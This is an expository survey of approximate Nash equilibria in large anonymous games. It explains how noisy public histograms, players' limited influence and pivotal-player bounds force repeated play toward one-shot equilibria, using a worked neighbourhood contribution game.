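# Approximate Nash Equilibria of Large Anonymous Games: How Noisy Public Histograms Limit Incentives, and How Fast the Gap Closes

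## Anonymous games, histograms and approximate equilibrium

In an anonymous game, each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on how many other players make each choice, but not on who those players are. For example, a commuter choosing between two roads cares how many cars share her road, but not who is driving them. Elections, auctions, many markets and the upkeep of common land often fit the same pattern. Economists have studied anonymous games with very large populations since the 1970s. Computer scientists began studying them in the 2000s, partly because a general game with a thousand players has too many payoffs to write down, while an anonymous one is manageable because its payoffs depend only on how many players make each choice.

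Most large groups meet more than once, so the members of a cartel or a fishing cooperative can reward or punish each other for what happened last season. Game theorists have long known that patient players can use such threats to sustain almost any pattern of behaviour. But when the members see only a rough count of what everybody did, one member's misconduct barely changes what the others see, so they can do little to punish her for it. Play in every round must then be close to a pattern that would be stable if that round were the only one. How close it must be depends on the size of the group, the noise in the count and the patience of the players.

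### Payoffs that depend on counts

Each of n players chooses one of the same k actions. For player i, the histogram h = (h₁, …, hₖ) gives the number of *other* players who choose each action, so its entries add up to n − 1. In an anonymous game, player i has a payoff table uᵢ(a, h), with one entry for each of her actions a and each possible h. All payoffs here are shifted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which does not change which action a player prefers. The tables may differ from player to player. For example, Liu (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* that two commuters who face the same traffic may value their time differently, and the game is still anonymous.

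A histogram is the share of players choosing each action in one round. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou (2014), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, use the word for h, the number of a player's opponents choosing each action. A player who knows n and her own action can convert either into the other, so the difference matters little.

An anonymous game takes far fewer numbers to write down than a general one. With n players and k actions, each player needs a payoff entry for each of her own actions combined with each of the C(n + k − 2, k − 1) ways to divide her n − 1 opponents among the k actions, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. With two actions, this is 2n entries per player and 2n² for the whole game. For any fixed k, the total grows in proportion to nᵏ. In a general game, a player's payoff may depend on exactly which opponent takes which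 action, so each player needs an entry for each of the kⁿ combinations of actions, and the whole game needs n·kⁿ. For a hundred players with two actions, the anonymous game needs 20,000 numbers and the general game roughly 1.3 × 10³². Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008) drew this comparison in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* to explain why anonymous games are among the few many-player games that a computer can read in.

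### The contribution game

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, begin with a passage from David Hume, who held that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, while a thousand cannot, because each will look for a pretext to leave the expense to the rest. A simple anonymous game puts this into numbers. Each of n neighbours contributes or does not. Let x be the share of the *others* who contribute. A neighbour enjoys a benefit of x, and pays a cost of 0.25 if she contributes herself. To fit the result into the range from 0 to 1, add 0.25 and divide by 1.25:

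- a contributor gets x / 1.25;
- a non-contributor gets (x + 0.25) / 1.25.

Sugaya and Wolitzky use a prisoner's dilemma of nearly the same form, in which a player gets the fraction of players who cooperate, minus a constant if she cooperates. In a game among five neighbours, each player's payoff table has ten entries, compared with 32 in a general five-player game with two actions.

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
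|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She contributes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| She does not | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

A neighbour gains 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 by not contributing, regardless of n and of what the others do. Yet each neighbour gets 0.8 if everybody contributes and 0.2 if nobody does.

### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

A player may also use a *mixed* strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. When the others randomise, h is random, and a player's expected payoff from action a is the average of uᵢ(a, h) over the possible h, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy profile (one strategy for each player) is a *Nash equilibrium* when no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one. The contribution game has exactly one, in which nobody contributes, because anyone who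 contributed with positive probability would gain by stopping.

In an *η-approximate Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than η by changing only her own strategy. We call η the *gap*, and the equilibrium is exact when η = 0.

What does a small gap imply for the neighbours? Suppose one of them contributes with probability p. If she gives it up altogether, she gains 0.2 on those occasions when she would have contributed and nothing on the others, so her expected gain is 0.2p. In an η-approximate equilibrium this cannot exceed η, and therefore

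p ≤ η / 0.2 = 5η.

With η = 0.01, no neighbour contributes with probability above 5%. Since the others contribute at most that often on average, and x is worth 0.8 per unit, no neighbour can expect more than 0.2 + 4η = 0.24, although all of them could get 0.8. Liu states the bound on the probability as a lemma for any game. The probability of an action, times how much worse it is than the best action, is at most the player's possible gain from deviating.

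The lemma also shows a weakness of the definition, which lets a player use a very bad action as long as she uses it rarely. A stricter notion, the *η-well-supported* equilibrium, requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to earn within η of her best action. In the contribution game, contributing always earns 0.2 less than the best action, so for any η below 0.2 a well-supported equilibrium allows no contributions, while the ordinary version allows them with probability 5η. Every well-supported equilibrium is also an approximate one with the same η, but the converse is false, and the usual conversion needs a very small starting gap when the game is large. By a lemma of Chen and colleagues that Liu restates, one can efficiently turn an approximate equilibrium into an η-well-supported one if its gap is at most η² / (16kn). For a thousand players, two actions and η =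 0.1, that gap is about 0.0000003. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou use the plain name "ε-Nash equilibrium" only for the well-supported kind.

The gap measures payoffs, so a profile with a small gap can still be far from equilibrium behaviour. In this game, the profile in which everybody contributes has a gap of exactly 0.2, although it is as far as possible from the only equilibrium. A theorem therefore excludes profiles in this game only if its upper bound on the gap is less than 0.2. Such a bound excludes less when the stakes are lower. If the cost of contributing were a tenth as large, with the same scaling, the same η would permit ten times the probability of contributing.

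### Influence and total variation distance

The *influence* λ of a game is the most that one player can change another player's payoff by switching actions while everyone else's action stays fixed. *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) introduced it as the game's Lipschitz constant, and both names are in use. In the contribution game, one neighbour's switch changes x by 1/(n − 1) and therefore another's payoff by 0.8/(n − 1), so λ is 0.008 with 101 neighbours and 0.0008 with 1,001.

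Influence concerns only the effect of someone's decision on other people's payoffs. However long the street becomes, a neighbour's own stake in her decision stays at 0.2, and the total benefit of her contribution to the others stays at 0.8. As the street gets longer, each of the others receives a smaller share of that 0.8 and so has less reason to notice whether she contributes.

Anonymity alone does not make a player's influence small, even though each player is only one in the count. Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games*, describe people deciding whether to go to a party, some of whom like an even number of guests and others an odd number. One guest more or less reverses everyone's satisfaction, however large the party is. Ruling out such jumps requires an additional assumption that payoffs change smoothly with the count. Gradwohl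 and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, consider a game in which people choose between staying at home and going out. If the payoff from going out, as a function of the share of others who are out, has a bounded slope, then influence falls in proportion to 1/n. Influence can also be small without anonymity. If each person cares only about her own friends in a network, identities matter, but no single friend matters much if she has enough of them.

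The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. It plays the role for probabilities that influence plays for payoffs. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. In an example that Liu uses for another purpose, two opponents either each choose action A independently with probability ½, or one always chooses A and the other never does. The number who choose A is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½, ¼ in the first case and 0, 1, 0 in the second, so the distance is ½ · (¼ + ½ + ¼) = ½. The average number is 1 in both cases, but a player who gets 1 if both opponents choose A and 0 otherwise has an expected payoff of ¼ in the first case and 0 in the second.

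Total variation distance is useful here because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If two distributions are a distance d apart, the expected value of any quantity in that range differs between them by at most d. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou applied this bound to the distribution of opponents' counts. It also applies to the distribution of what players observe, and so to the future payoffs that depend on those observations.

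### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Now let the same n players play the same game in rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Game theorists call the one-shot game the *stage game*. A player weighs each round by a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1: a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. Her payoff in the repeated game is

(1 − δ) · (u⁰ + δu¹ + δ²u² + …),

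where uᵗ is what she gets in round t. The factor 1 − δ, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, explains in lecture slides for MIT, puts the repeated game and the stage game on the same scale. Someone who gets 1 in every round has a repeated-game payoff of 1, and someone who gets 1 today and nothing afterwards has 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9, an extra 0.2 in a single round is worth only 0.02, and everything from the next round on carries a weight of 0.9.

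Playing a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, but repetition can also allow others. Suppose that after every round each neighbour sees what everybody did, and that all follow the same rule: contribute until someone fails to, then never contribute again. A neighbour who keeps to the rule gets 0.8 in every round. One who stops contributing gets 1 in that round and 0.2 in every later round, for a discounted average of (1 − δ) + 0.2δ = 1 − 0.8δ. Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever δ ≥ ¼. The threat is credible because once everyone has stopped contributing, nobody can gain by starting again alone.

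This calculation does not involve n, so a thousand neighbours can drain Hume's meadow under the same conditions as two. Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that in their version of the game, one binary signal per round, indicating whether anyone defected, is enough for a group of any size to cooperate.

The *folk theorem* generalises this. A list of payoffs, one per player, is *feasible* if the players can reach it by some combination of actions, possibly by taking turns or using a public lottery. A player's *minmax* payoff is the lowest the others can hold her to when she foresees what they will do and responds as well as she can. In the contribution game this is 0.2, since the worst the others can do is contribute nothing. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everybody strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game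 does. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to every feasible list that gives each player strictly more than her minmax payoff. For each such list there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields exactly that list. Their theorem assumes that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Manea explains why some such condition is necessary. Punishing one player may hurt the punishers, who then need a reward, and nobody can reward them separately if their payoffs always move together with hers.

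Friedman's version already covers everything for the neighbours, because the stage-game equilibrium gives each of them exactly her minmax of 0.2. Patient players can therefore sustain any equal payoff above 0.2 and up to 0.8. They can also sustain some unequal payoffs. Suppose four of the five neighbours always contribute and the fifth never does, and all contributions stop if one of the four drops out. The four get 0.6 each, and the fifth gets 1. A contributor who drops out gets 0.8 once and 0.2 thereafter, so the arrangement holds for any δ of at least ⅓.

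Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) remark in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that this abundance of equilibria is both good and bad. Patient players can achieve cooperation that one round would never support, but in many games they can also get stuck in an outcome worse than any stage-game equilibrium. A theory that permits nearly every outcome also predicts very little. The contribution game avoids the worse outcomes because no player can push a neighbour's payoff below 0.2.

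### When the public sees only a noisy count

In a game with *imperfect public monitoring*, players do not see each other's actions directly. At the end of each round they all observe the same *public signal* s, whose probability depends on the actions they have just taken. A player's strategy is *public* if it depends only on past signals and not on her own past actions. A *perfect public equilibrium* is a profile of public strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium for the rest of the game after every history of signals. The restriction to public strategies is milder than it looks because, as Manea shows, a player has a public strategy among her best replies if everybody else uses one.

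After any public history, a player's payoff splits into two parts:

(1 − δ) × (expected payoff in this round) + δ × (expected payoff from the next round on).

The other players can respond to her action only through the signal, so her action affects her own future only by changing the probabilities of the signals.

The folk theorem can hold even when signals are imperfect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a version of it for perfect public equilibria. Their central condition is that, for each pair of players, there are action profiles at which no deviation by one produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by the other. A noisy count of contributors can meet this condition when one neighbour contributes and the other does not, because a switch by the contributor lowers the expected count and a switch by the other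 raises it. So on a street of a given length, sufficiently patient neighbours may still cooperate.

But the order of limits matters. The folk theorem fixes the game, including the number of players n, and lets δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky object that real players can be patient without being patient relative to the size of their group. An analysis of large populations should instead fix δ and let n grow.

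Pai and colleagues consider the natural signal for an anonymous game, a *noisy histogram*: after each round everybody sees the share of players who chose each action, plus a normally distributed error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.05. On a street of a thousand, one neighbour who stops contributing lowers the true share by 0.001, a fiftieth of the standard deviation. The earlier rule, which ends all contributions at the first sign of a shortfall, would now be triggered in about half of the rounds in which everyone contributed. Any more forgiving rule has to deter a deviation that the error almost completely hides. Pai and colleagues measure how well the error hides it using differential privacy, a standard from computer science, while others have used total variation distance or the information content of the signal. They all ask how large the gap in any one round of an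 equilibrium can be when δ is fixed and the public sees only a noisy histogram, and how many neighbours it takes to force that gap below the 0.2 that full contribution requires.

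## 1973 to 2001: From a continuum of players to noisy public signals

### Games with a continuum of players

Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to populations so large that no single player matters. The players are modelled as points of an interval, and the share of players choosing an action is the total length of the points that choose it. A single point has length zero, so one player who switches actions doesn't change any share. Schmeidler borrowed the mathematics from the economics of markets with a continuum of traders. The main result is that a game has an equilibrium in *pure* strategies, meaning that nobody randomises, if each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the shares (Azrieli and Shmaya's phrasing of the restriction).

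Finite anonymous games need not have a pure equilibrium. Suppose n players, with n even, each choose A or B. Half are conformists, whose payoff is the share of the other players who choose the same action as they do. The rest are contrarians, whose payoff is the share of the other players who choose differently. If more than half of all players choose A, every contrarian on A gains by switching. In a pure equilibrium, only conformists could then be on A, but there are only n/2 of them. The same argument rules out a majority for B. If exactly half choose A, each conformist has n/2 − 1 others on her own action and n/2 on the other one, so she gains by switching. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium for any even n. In the continuum, it is an equilibrium for half of each group to choose A and half to choose B, because every player then gets ½ from either action.

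Ten years later Rashid (1983), in *Equilibrium points of non-atomic games*, showed that large finite populations have approximate pure equilibria. Azrieli and Shmaya, whose own proof for anonymous games follows Rashid's, credit that paper with the first result of this kind. With two actions, for example, suppose ten neighbours are indifferent between contributing and not, and each contributes with probability 0.37, so the expected number of contributors is 3.7. That number stays the same if three neighbours always contribute, six never do, and one does so with probability 0.7. If the last one then picks either action, everyone has a fixed action that was among her best replies, and the expected number has changed by less than one. With k actions, the Shapley–Folkman theorem implies that at most k − 1 players need to be rounded in this way, however large n is. If payoffs change smoothly with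 the shares of players choosing each action, moving k − 1 players out of n changes payoffs very little, and the gap goes to zero as n grows.

In the game of conformists and contrarians, suppose n is a multiple of four and half of each group chooses each action. A conformist then gains 1/(n − 1) by switching, and a contrarian loses the same amount. The most any player can gain by switching is therefore one third with four players and about 0.01 with a hundred. For a game played once, the continuum model approximates a large finite population well.

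### The same game, repeated

In repeated games, a continuum of players can be a very bad approximation of a large finite population. Suppose a continuum of neighbours plays the contribution game every round and sees the exact share of contributors. If everyone but one neighbour contributes, the share is still 1, so nobody can react to her refusal. She gains 0.2 in that round and loses nothing later. This holds after every history and for every discount factor, so in equilibrium practically nobody contributes and everyone gets 0.2.

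On a finite street, neighbours can follow the rule of contributing until someone fails to, and never again after that, using only an exact public count. One refusal lowers the count from n to n − 1, and everybody sees it. Full contribution, with a payoff of 0.8, is therefore an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.25, whether there are two neighbours or a million. In the limit game, with a continuum of neighbours, the payoff drops to 0.2.

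The same problem arises in other games. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) examined whether the folk theorem survives in a repeated market where firms choose quantities and their number grows without bound. It survives if and only if demand grows at the same rate as the number of firms and the price in one-shot competition stays strictly below the supremum of marginal cost. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, called the discrepancy a paradox and found it in the theories of durable-goods monopoly and corporate takeovers.

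Takeovers show that large finite games and games with a continuum of players can differ even without infinite repetition, as long as somebody reacts to what the crowd does. Suppose a hundred shareholders own one share each, worth 1 now and 2 if a raider gains control. The raider needs fifty shares and offers 1.5 for each, provided that fifty come in. If exactly fifty holders accept, each of them is decisive. A holder who accepts gets 1.5, while one who refuses makes the bid fail and keeps a share worth 1. So the bid can succeed. With a continuum of shareholders, nobody is decisive. If the bid were going to succeed, each seller would do better to keep a share worth 2, so a bid of 1.5 must fail.

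In each of these cases, the finite model depends on the implausible assumption that a thousand or a million people notice when exactly one contribution or share is missing.

### Green and Sabourian add noise

Edward Green was the first to remove the discontinuity. Cournot had argued that markets with many firms are competitive, and Stigler had described cartels whose members detect and punish those who undercut the agreed price. Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, which first appeared in 1980, showed that Stigler's kind of equilibrium breaks down in a market with many firms, unless information is extraordinarily precise, because a single firm is not visible enough. His proof compares small markets with large ones in two ways. In the first, the market grows by adding copies of itself, so the ratio of firms to consumers and the competitive prices stay the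 same while each firm's weight falls. In the second, each agent has weight 1/n, so the characteristics and actions of the whole market form a random vector whose distribution can be compared directly with that of a continuum.

Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, put the argument into a general form. In each round the players choose actions, and m(a) denotes the share of players choosing each action. A public outcome x is then drawn from a probability distribution G(m(a)), and each player's payoff depends on her own action and on x. G does not depend on which players chose which actions. On the street, x could be a noisy estimate of the share of contributors.

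The essential assumption in both papers is that G is continuous, meaning that a small change in the shares causes only a small change in the probabilities of the outcomes. Pai and colleagues point out that the change in probabilities is measured by total variation distance. Announcing an exact count violates this assumption. Shares of 1 and 0.999 lead with certainty to announcements of 1 and 0.999, so the distance between the two distributions is 1, the largest possible. Adding a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces the distance to about 0.008.

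Continuity makes players nearly myopic. One player among n can change the shares by at most 1/n, so by continuity her effect on the distribution of the outcome goes to zero as n grows. The others base their future play only on the outcomes, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so her effect on her own expected future payoff also goes to zero. Because the discount factor is fixed, no threat or promise can outweigh a gain of, say, 0.01 today once the population is large enough. Sabourian proved that in a large enough population, each equilibrium of the repeated game consists of approximate Nash equilibria of the one-shot game. Finite games also provide a check on the continuum model. If a sequence of finite games converges to a continuum game, the actions played in their equilibria converge, under stated conditions, to an equilibrium of the continuum game.

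The two papers differ in the strategies they allow. Green considered only trigger strategies, in which players cooperate until the public outcome falls into a specified range and then switch to a one-shot equilibrium. This left open whether a more complex scheme of rewards and punishments could sustain cooperation in a large group. Sabourian answered this question for all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every player's plan remains optimal after every history. In both papers, the game is anonymous and players condition their actions on public outcomes.

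Neither result gives the population size required. Continuity implies only that one player's effect shrinks as the population grows, and it could shrink arbitrarily slowly. If the effect shrank like 1/ln n, both theorems would apply, but it would take about 10⁴³ neighbours to bring it below 0.01.

### How much noise is enough

Levine and Pesendorfer showed that the paradox disappears when players' actions are observed with noise, provided the aggregate noise does not vanish too rapidly as the population grows. Noise alone is not enough, because individual errors tend to cancel out in a large population.

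The contribution game makes it possible to work out when noise is too small. Suppose contributions stop for good whenever the public signal falls into some alarm range. Let q be the chance of an alarm in a round when everyone means to contribute, and q + d the chance when one neighbour refuses. Cooperation then ends by accident with probability q in every round, and it is worth

0.6(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δq)

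more than the 0.2 that each neighbour gets after an alarm. By refusing, she gains 0.2(1 − δ) now and loses this amount with additional probability d, weighted by δ. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium exactly if

d ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ) + q/3.

With an exact count, d = 1 and q = 0, and the condition reduces to δ ≥ 0.25 again.

Suppose next that a clerk counts the contributions and is off by −1, 0 or +1, each with probability one third. When everyone contributes, the clerk announces at least n − 1. When one neighbour refuses, the clerk announces n − 2 with probability one third. If the neighbours stop contributing only after an announcement of n − 2 or less, there are no false alarms, d is one third, and full contribution is an equilibrium for every n once δ reaches 0.5. The clerk's error raises the patience required, but by the same amount for every n, because the error and the effect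 of one neighbour both shrink like 1/n as shares of the total.

Noise in the players' own actions has a different effect. Suppose each neighbour *trembles* with probability τ = 0.02, meaning that a coin toss replaces her intended action, so she does the opposite of what she intended 1% of the time. The standard deviation of the share of contributors now falls like 1/√n, while one neighbour's effect on that share falls faster, like 1/n. Her refusal to contribute therefore becomes harder to detect as the street grows, even if the public sees the realised actions without error.

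Sugaya and Wolitzky use trembles to overturn their own example of one binary signal that lets a group of any size cooperate. The signal shows whether all realised actions were contributions. One neighbour's decision makes a difference only if none of the others has trembled, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. Trembles reduce the gain from refusing and the value of cooperation in the same proportion, so the condition on d still applies, with these results:

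| Neighbours | Chance of a false alarm per round (q) | Added chance of an alarm if one refuses (d) | Smallest δ for full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 0.28 |
| 50 | 39% | 60% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 63% | 36% | 0.69 |
| 137 | 75% | 25% | 0.998 |
| 200 | 87% | 13% | none |

With 138 or more neighbours, no discount factor below 1 is enough. Stopping contributions after only some of the alarms does not help, since the neighbours would then ignore false and justified alarms in the same proportion. They could, however, use a better signal, such as an alarm that goes off only when more than ten contributions are missing. How much a better signal can achieve depends on how many people can matter for one public outcome at the same time.

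### How many players can be pivotal

In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996; journal version 2000) answered this for any rule that turns players' noisy actions into a public outcome. They define a player's influence as the change she can cause in the probability of the outcome. Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, call this her *effect*, which avoids confusion with λ, a player's influence on others' payoffs.

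Let cᵢ be 1 if neighbour i's action turns out to be a contribution and 0 if not. The cᵢ are independent, with probabilities pᵢ. Let f(c) be the probability of the outcome, say an alarm, when the realised actions are c = (c₁, …, cₙ). The effect of neighbour i is

dᵢ = E[f | cᵢ = 1] − E[f | cᵢ = 0].

Suppose that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at least v for everyone, with v above 0, so that nobody's action is certain. Trembles ensure this with v = (τ/2)(1 − τ/2). Whatever the rule f, the average size of the effects is then at most

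1 / (2√(nv)).

If every action is a fair coin toss, v is ¼ and the bound is 1/√n.

A short proof uses only averages and variances. It is close to proofs by Gradwohl and colleagues and by Cerf in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024).

1. Multiply f by cᵢ − pᵢ and take the expectation. With probability pᵢ the factor is 1 − pᵢ, and otherwise it is −pᵢ, so the result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢ. The effect of a player is thus, up to a known factor, the covariance between her action and the outcome.
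2. Divide by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), reverse the sign for players whose effect is negative, and add up over all players. This gives a random variable Z, a weighted sum of the terms cᵢ − pᵢ, for which E[f·Z] is the sum of the sizes of all effects.
3. Z has mean zero, so replacing f by f − ½ changes nothing. Since f lies between 0 and 1, f − ½ never exceeds ½ in size, and the sum of the effects is at most ½·E|Z|.
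4. The terms of Z are independent, so their variances add up, to n/v at most. The average of |Z| cannot exceed its standard deviation, √(n/v). Divide ½√(n/v) by n to get the bound.

The proof works because the outcome f has a fixed amount of variation, so on average it can be only slightly correlated with each of many independent actions.

The inequality in step 3 becomes an equality, and players' effects are largest, when f is 1 whenever Z is positive and 0 whenever Z is negative. For fair coins this is simple majority rule, as Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky found. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a vote is decisive if the others are evenly split, and Cerf gives the probability of this for large n as √(2/(πn)), or about 0.80/√n. At p = ½, Gradwohl and colleagues' lemma, converted to outcomes between 0 and 1, gives a bound of 1/√n. Cerf's theorem, which covers outcomes that a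 further contribution can only make likelier, gives 1.41/√n for an outcome of probability ½. Becker (2012), in *A note on the number of α-pivotal players*, found that all bounds of this type grow at the same rate apart from constant factors, and derived one from a variance decomposition that Mailath and Postlewaite had used in 1990 for bargaining with many agents.

For general p, the rule that gives one neighbour the most influence raises an alarm when the number of contributions falls below its mean. For large n, one neighbour then changes the probability of an alarm by about 0.40/√(np(1 − p)). On a street of a thousand with τ = 0.02, a deliberate refusal raises that probability by about 0.12, compared with 0.00004 under the all-or-nothing signal. But the alarm also goes off in roughly half of all rounds in which everyone intends to contribute, and at δ = 0.9 full contribution would require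 an effect of about 0.2. A cutoff further from the mean causes fewer false alarms but makes one neighbour less likely to be decisive. With the best cutoff, δ = 0.9 is enough to sustain full contribution among up to roughly 800 neighbours, against 126 with the all-or-nothing signal.

A player's effect differs from the probability that she is decisive. Gradwohl and colleagues illustrate this with parity. Suppose the signal shows only whether the number of contributors is odd, and everyone's action is a fair coin toss. Changing any one neighbour's action flips the signal, so each neighbour is always decisive. But the number is odd with probability ½ whatever she does, so her effect is zero, and no reward tied to the signal can give her a reason to contribute.

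The bound on the average also limits the number of players with a large effect. If K players each have an effect above α, steps 1 to 4 applied to them alone give Kα < ½√(K/v), and therefore

K < 1 / (4vα²).

This bound does not depend on the total population. With fair coins and α = 0.01, fewer than 10,000 players can be pivotal, whether the population is a town or a whole country. A rule can concentrate the effects on a few people, but it cannot give everyone in a large population a substantial effect. For example, if the outcome is the majority among nine named players, each of the nine has an effect of 70/256, or about 0.27, and nobody else has any.

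This argument relies on independence between the players' actions. Gradwohl and colleagues showed that a bound of the same kind holds when the actions are only pairwise independent, since step 4 uses nothing more. If everybody always takes the same action, however, every action predicts the outcome perfectly, and all n players count as pivotal by the definition. The definition then no longer measures the effect of a deviation, because E[f | cᵢ = 0] also includes what player i's refusal reveals about the others. The quantity dᵢ equals the change a player causes by acting differently only when the actions are independent.

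### Why a few signal values cannot discipline many players

An alarm has two values, on or off. Public signals can have more: a price quoted to the nearest cent, a grade from A to F, a rounded share. Suppose the signal has m possible values. The steps above apply to each of them, with f as the probability of that value. For a rare value the bound is tighter, since in Cerf's version it shrinks with the square root of the value's own probability. Add the m bounds up, and the total variation distance that one player's action causes in the signal is, on average over the players, at most

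½ √(m / (nv)).

The average can stay away from zero only if the number of signal values grows at least in proportion to the number of players. With τ = 0.02, a million neighbours and a signal with a hundred values, the average is at most 0.05. The bound is the same whether the neighbours are anonymous or can be told apart.

*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies games in which one large player observes each of many small players separately, with noise. Anonymity does not protect the small players, but the equilibria still converge to those of the game with a continuum of small players if the number of the large player's actions stays bounded as the number of small players grows. For example, a mayor might receive a report on every household, correct 99 times out of 100, but be able only to repair the road or leave it. The reports would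 expose a household that refuses to contribute, but households care about the road and not about the reports. Because the road has only two states, few households can have much effect on it. The argument fails if the mayor can fine each of n households separately, because there are then 2ⁿ possible combinations of fines.

Many signal values are necessary to discipline a large group, but they are not sufficient. The exact count of realised contributions has n + 1 possible values, enough that the bound no longer rules anything out, but trembles still make a single neighbour's action hard to detect from the count. Switching her realised action shifts the distribution of the count by one, and the resulting total variation distance is the probability of the most likely count among the others, about 0.40/√(np(1 − p)). She has the same effect under the best yes-or-no alarm, so by this measure the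 neighbours gain nothing from seeing the full count. To discipline the group, they would have to know *who* failed to contribute. Sugaya and Wolitzky later showed that the logarithm of the number of signal values must grow in proportion to n, which is much stricter than requiring the number itself to do so.

In 2001 Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky applied the pivotal-player bound to repeated games. A player who has little effect on the public signal can barely change how others respond, so she plays nearly as if the current round were the only one. Only a bounded number of players can have more than a given effect in any round, so almost everyone in a large population behaves this way. The argument also works when payoffs and strategies depend on players' identities, so it extends Sabourian's theorem beyond anonymous games, and it gives a simpler proof of the original. It also allows exceptions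 that an anonymous signal would rule out. For example, the nine named players above may be held to contributions that nobody could enforce on the rest.

The bound on effects has explicit constants, but the theorem on repeated games is again a limit result. Pai and colleagues later replaced the limit with a bound for a given population. They also say that the conditions on signals in this literature can be hard to verify in a particular game.

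## 2004 to 2013: One-shot games and the gap under smooth payoffs

How fast the gap of a one-shot game goes to zero as the population grows depends on how sharply payoffs react to the histogram. Suppose player i's payoff is a function uᵢ(a, x) of her own action a and the shares x = (x₁, …, xₖ) of the *other* players who choose each action. Payoffs are *smooth* with slope L if a change of the shares from x to y changes the payoff by at most

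L · (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₖ − yₖ|).

An opponent who switches actions lowers one action's share by 1/(n − 1) and raises another's by the same amount, so the influence λ is at most 2L/(n − 1). In the contribution game, L is 0.4.

The size of the gap also depends on what the players do. If everybody randomises as in the continuum equilibrium, the gap is at most of order 1/√n. In an exact equilibrium the gap is zero, but a player who sees afterwards what everybody did may regret her choice, typically by an amount of order 1/√n. If the players play suitable fixed actions, the gap is of order 1/n.

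### Playing the continuum equilibrium in a finite population

Assume for simplicity that all players have the same payoff function u. Let p = (p₁, …, pₖ) be an equilibrium of the continuum game, so that every action with a positive share is a best reply to p. Let each of n players choose her action at random with probabilities p.

1. Among a player's n − 1 opponents, the share xₐ who choose action a has mean pₐ and standard deviation √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)/(n − 1)). The k standard deviations add up to at most √((k − 1)/(n − 1)), which they reach when all actions are equally likely. The expected value of |x₁ − p₁| + … + |xₖ − pₖ| is therefore less than √(k/(n − 1)).
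2. By smoothness, the expected payoff of any action a differs from u(a, p) by at most L√(k/(n − 1)).
3. In the continuum, no action is better than the ones in use. In the finite game, an alternative may turn out better by the amount in step 2, and the action in use may turn out worse by the same amount. The gap is therefore at most

2L√(k/(n − 1)).

The argument applies separately to each action in use, so the profile is also well-supported with the same η. With L = 1 and two actions, the bound is 0.28 for 101 players and 0.028 for 10,001.

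The bound can greatly overstate the gap. In Gradwohl and Kalai's main example, a model of social isolation in a pandemic, staying at home pays h and going out pays 1 − x, where x is the share of the others who are out. In the continuum equilibrium, a share 1 − h goes out. If h = 0.7, each player in a finite population goes out with probability 0.3. The expected payoff from going out is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the same as from staying at home, so the gap is exactly zero for every n. This happens because the payoff is linear in x, so random deviations of x from its mean don't change the expected payoff. If the payoff is curved but its slope changes gradually, they change it only slightly, and the gap falls like 1/n.

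A kink in the payoff prevents this cancelling. Suppose people like a restaurant best when exactly half of the others are there, so that going out pays 1 − 2|x − ½|, where x is the share of the others who go out, and staying at home pays 1. With a continuum of people, half can go out and everyone gets 1. If each of 101 people tosses a coin instead, the share usually differs from ½, and going out pays only 0.92 on average. Tossing the coin therefore pays 0.96 on average, while staying at home for certain pays 1, so the gap is 0.04. With 10,001 people the gap is 0.004. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so no general bound for this way of playing can shrink faster than that.

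In many applications, a player's own action adds to the congestion she faces. For this case, Yardim, Cayci and He (2025), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games*, proved that the gap is at most 4L/√n + L(2√2 + 4)/n, where L is the slope measured in Euclidean distance. One of their applications is the Tor network, in which two to three million users each choose an entry node. If L were 1, the gap with two million users would be at most 0.003. If the players have found the continuum equilibrium only approximately, their error is added to the gap.

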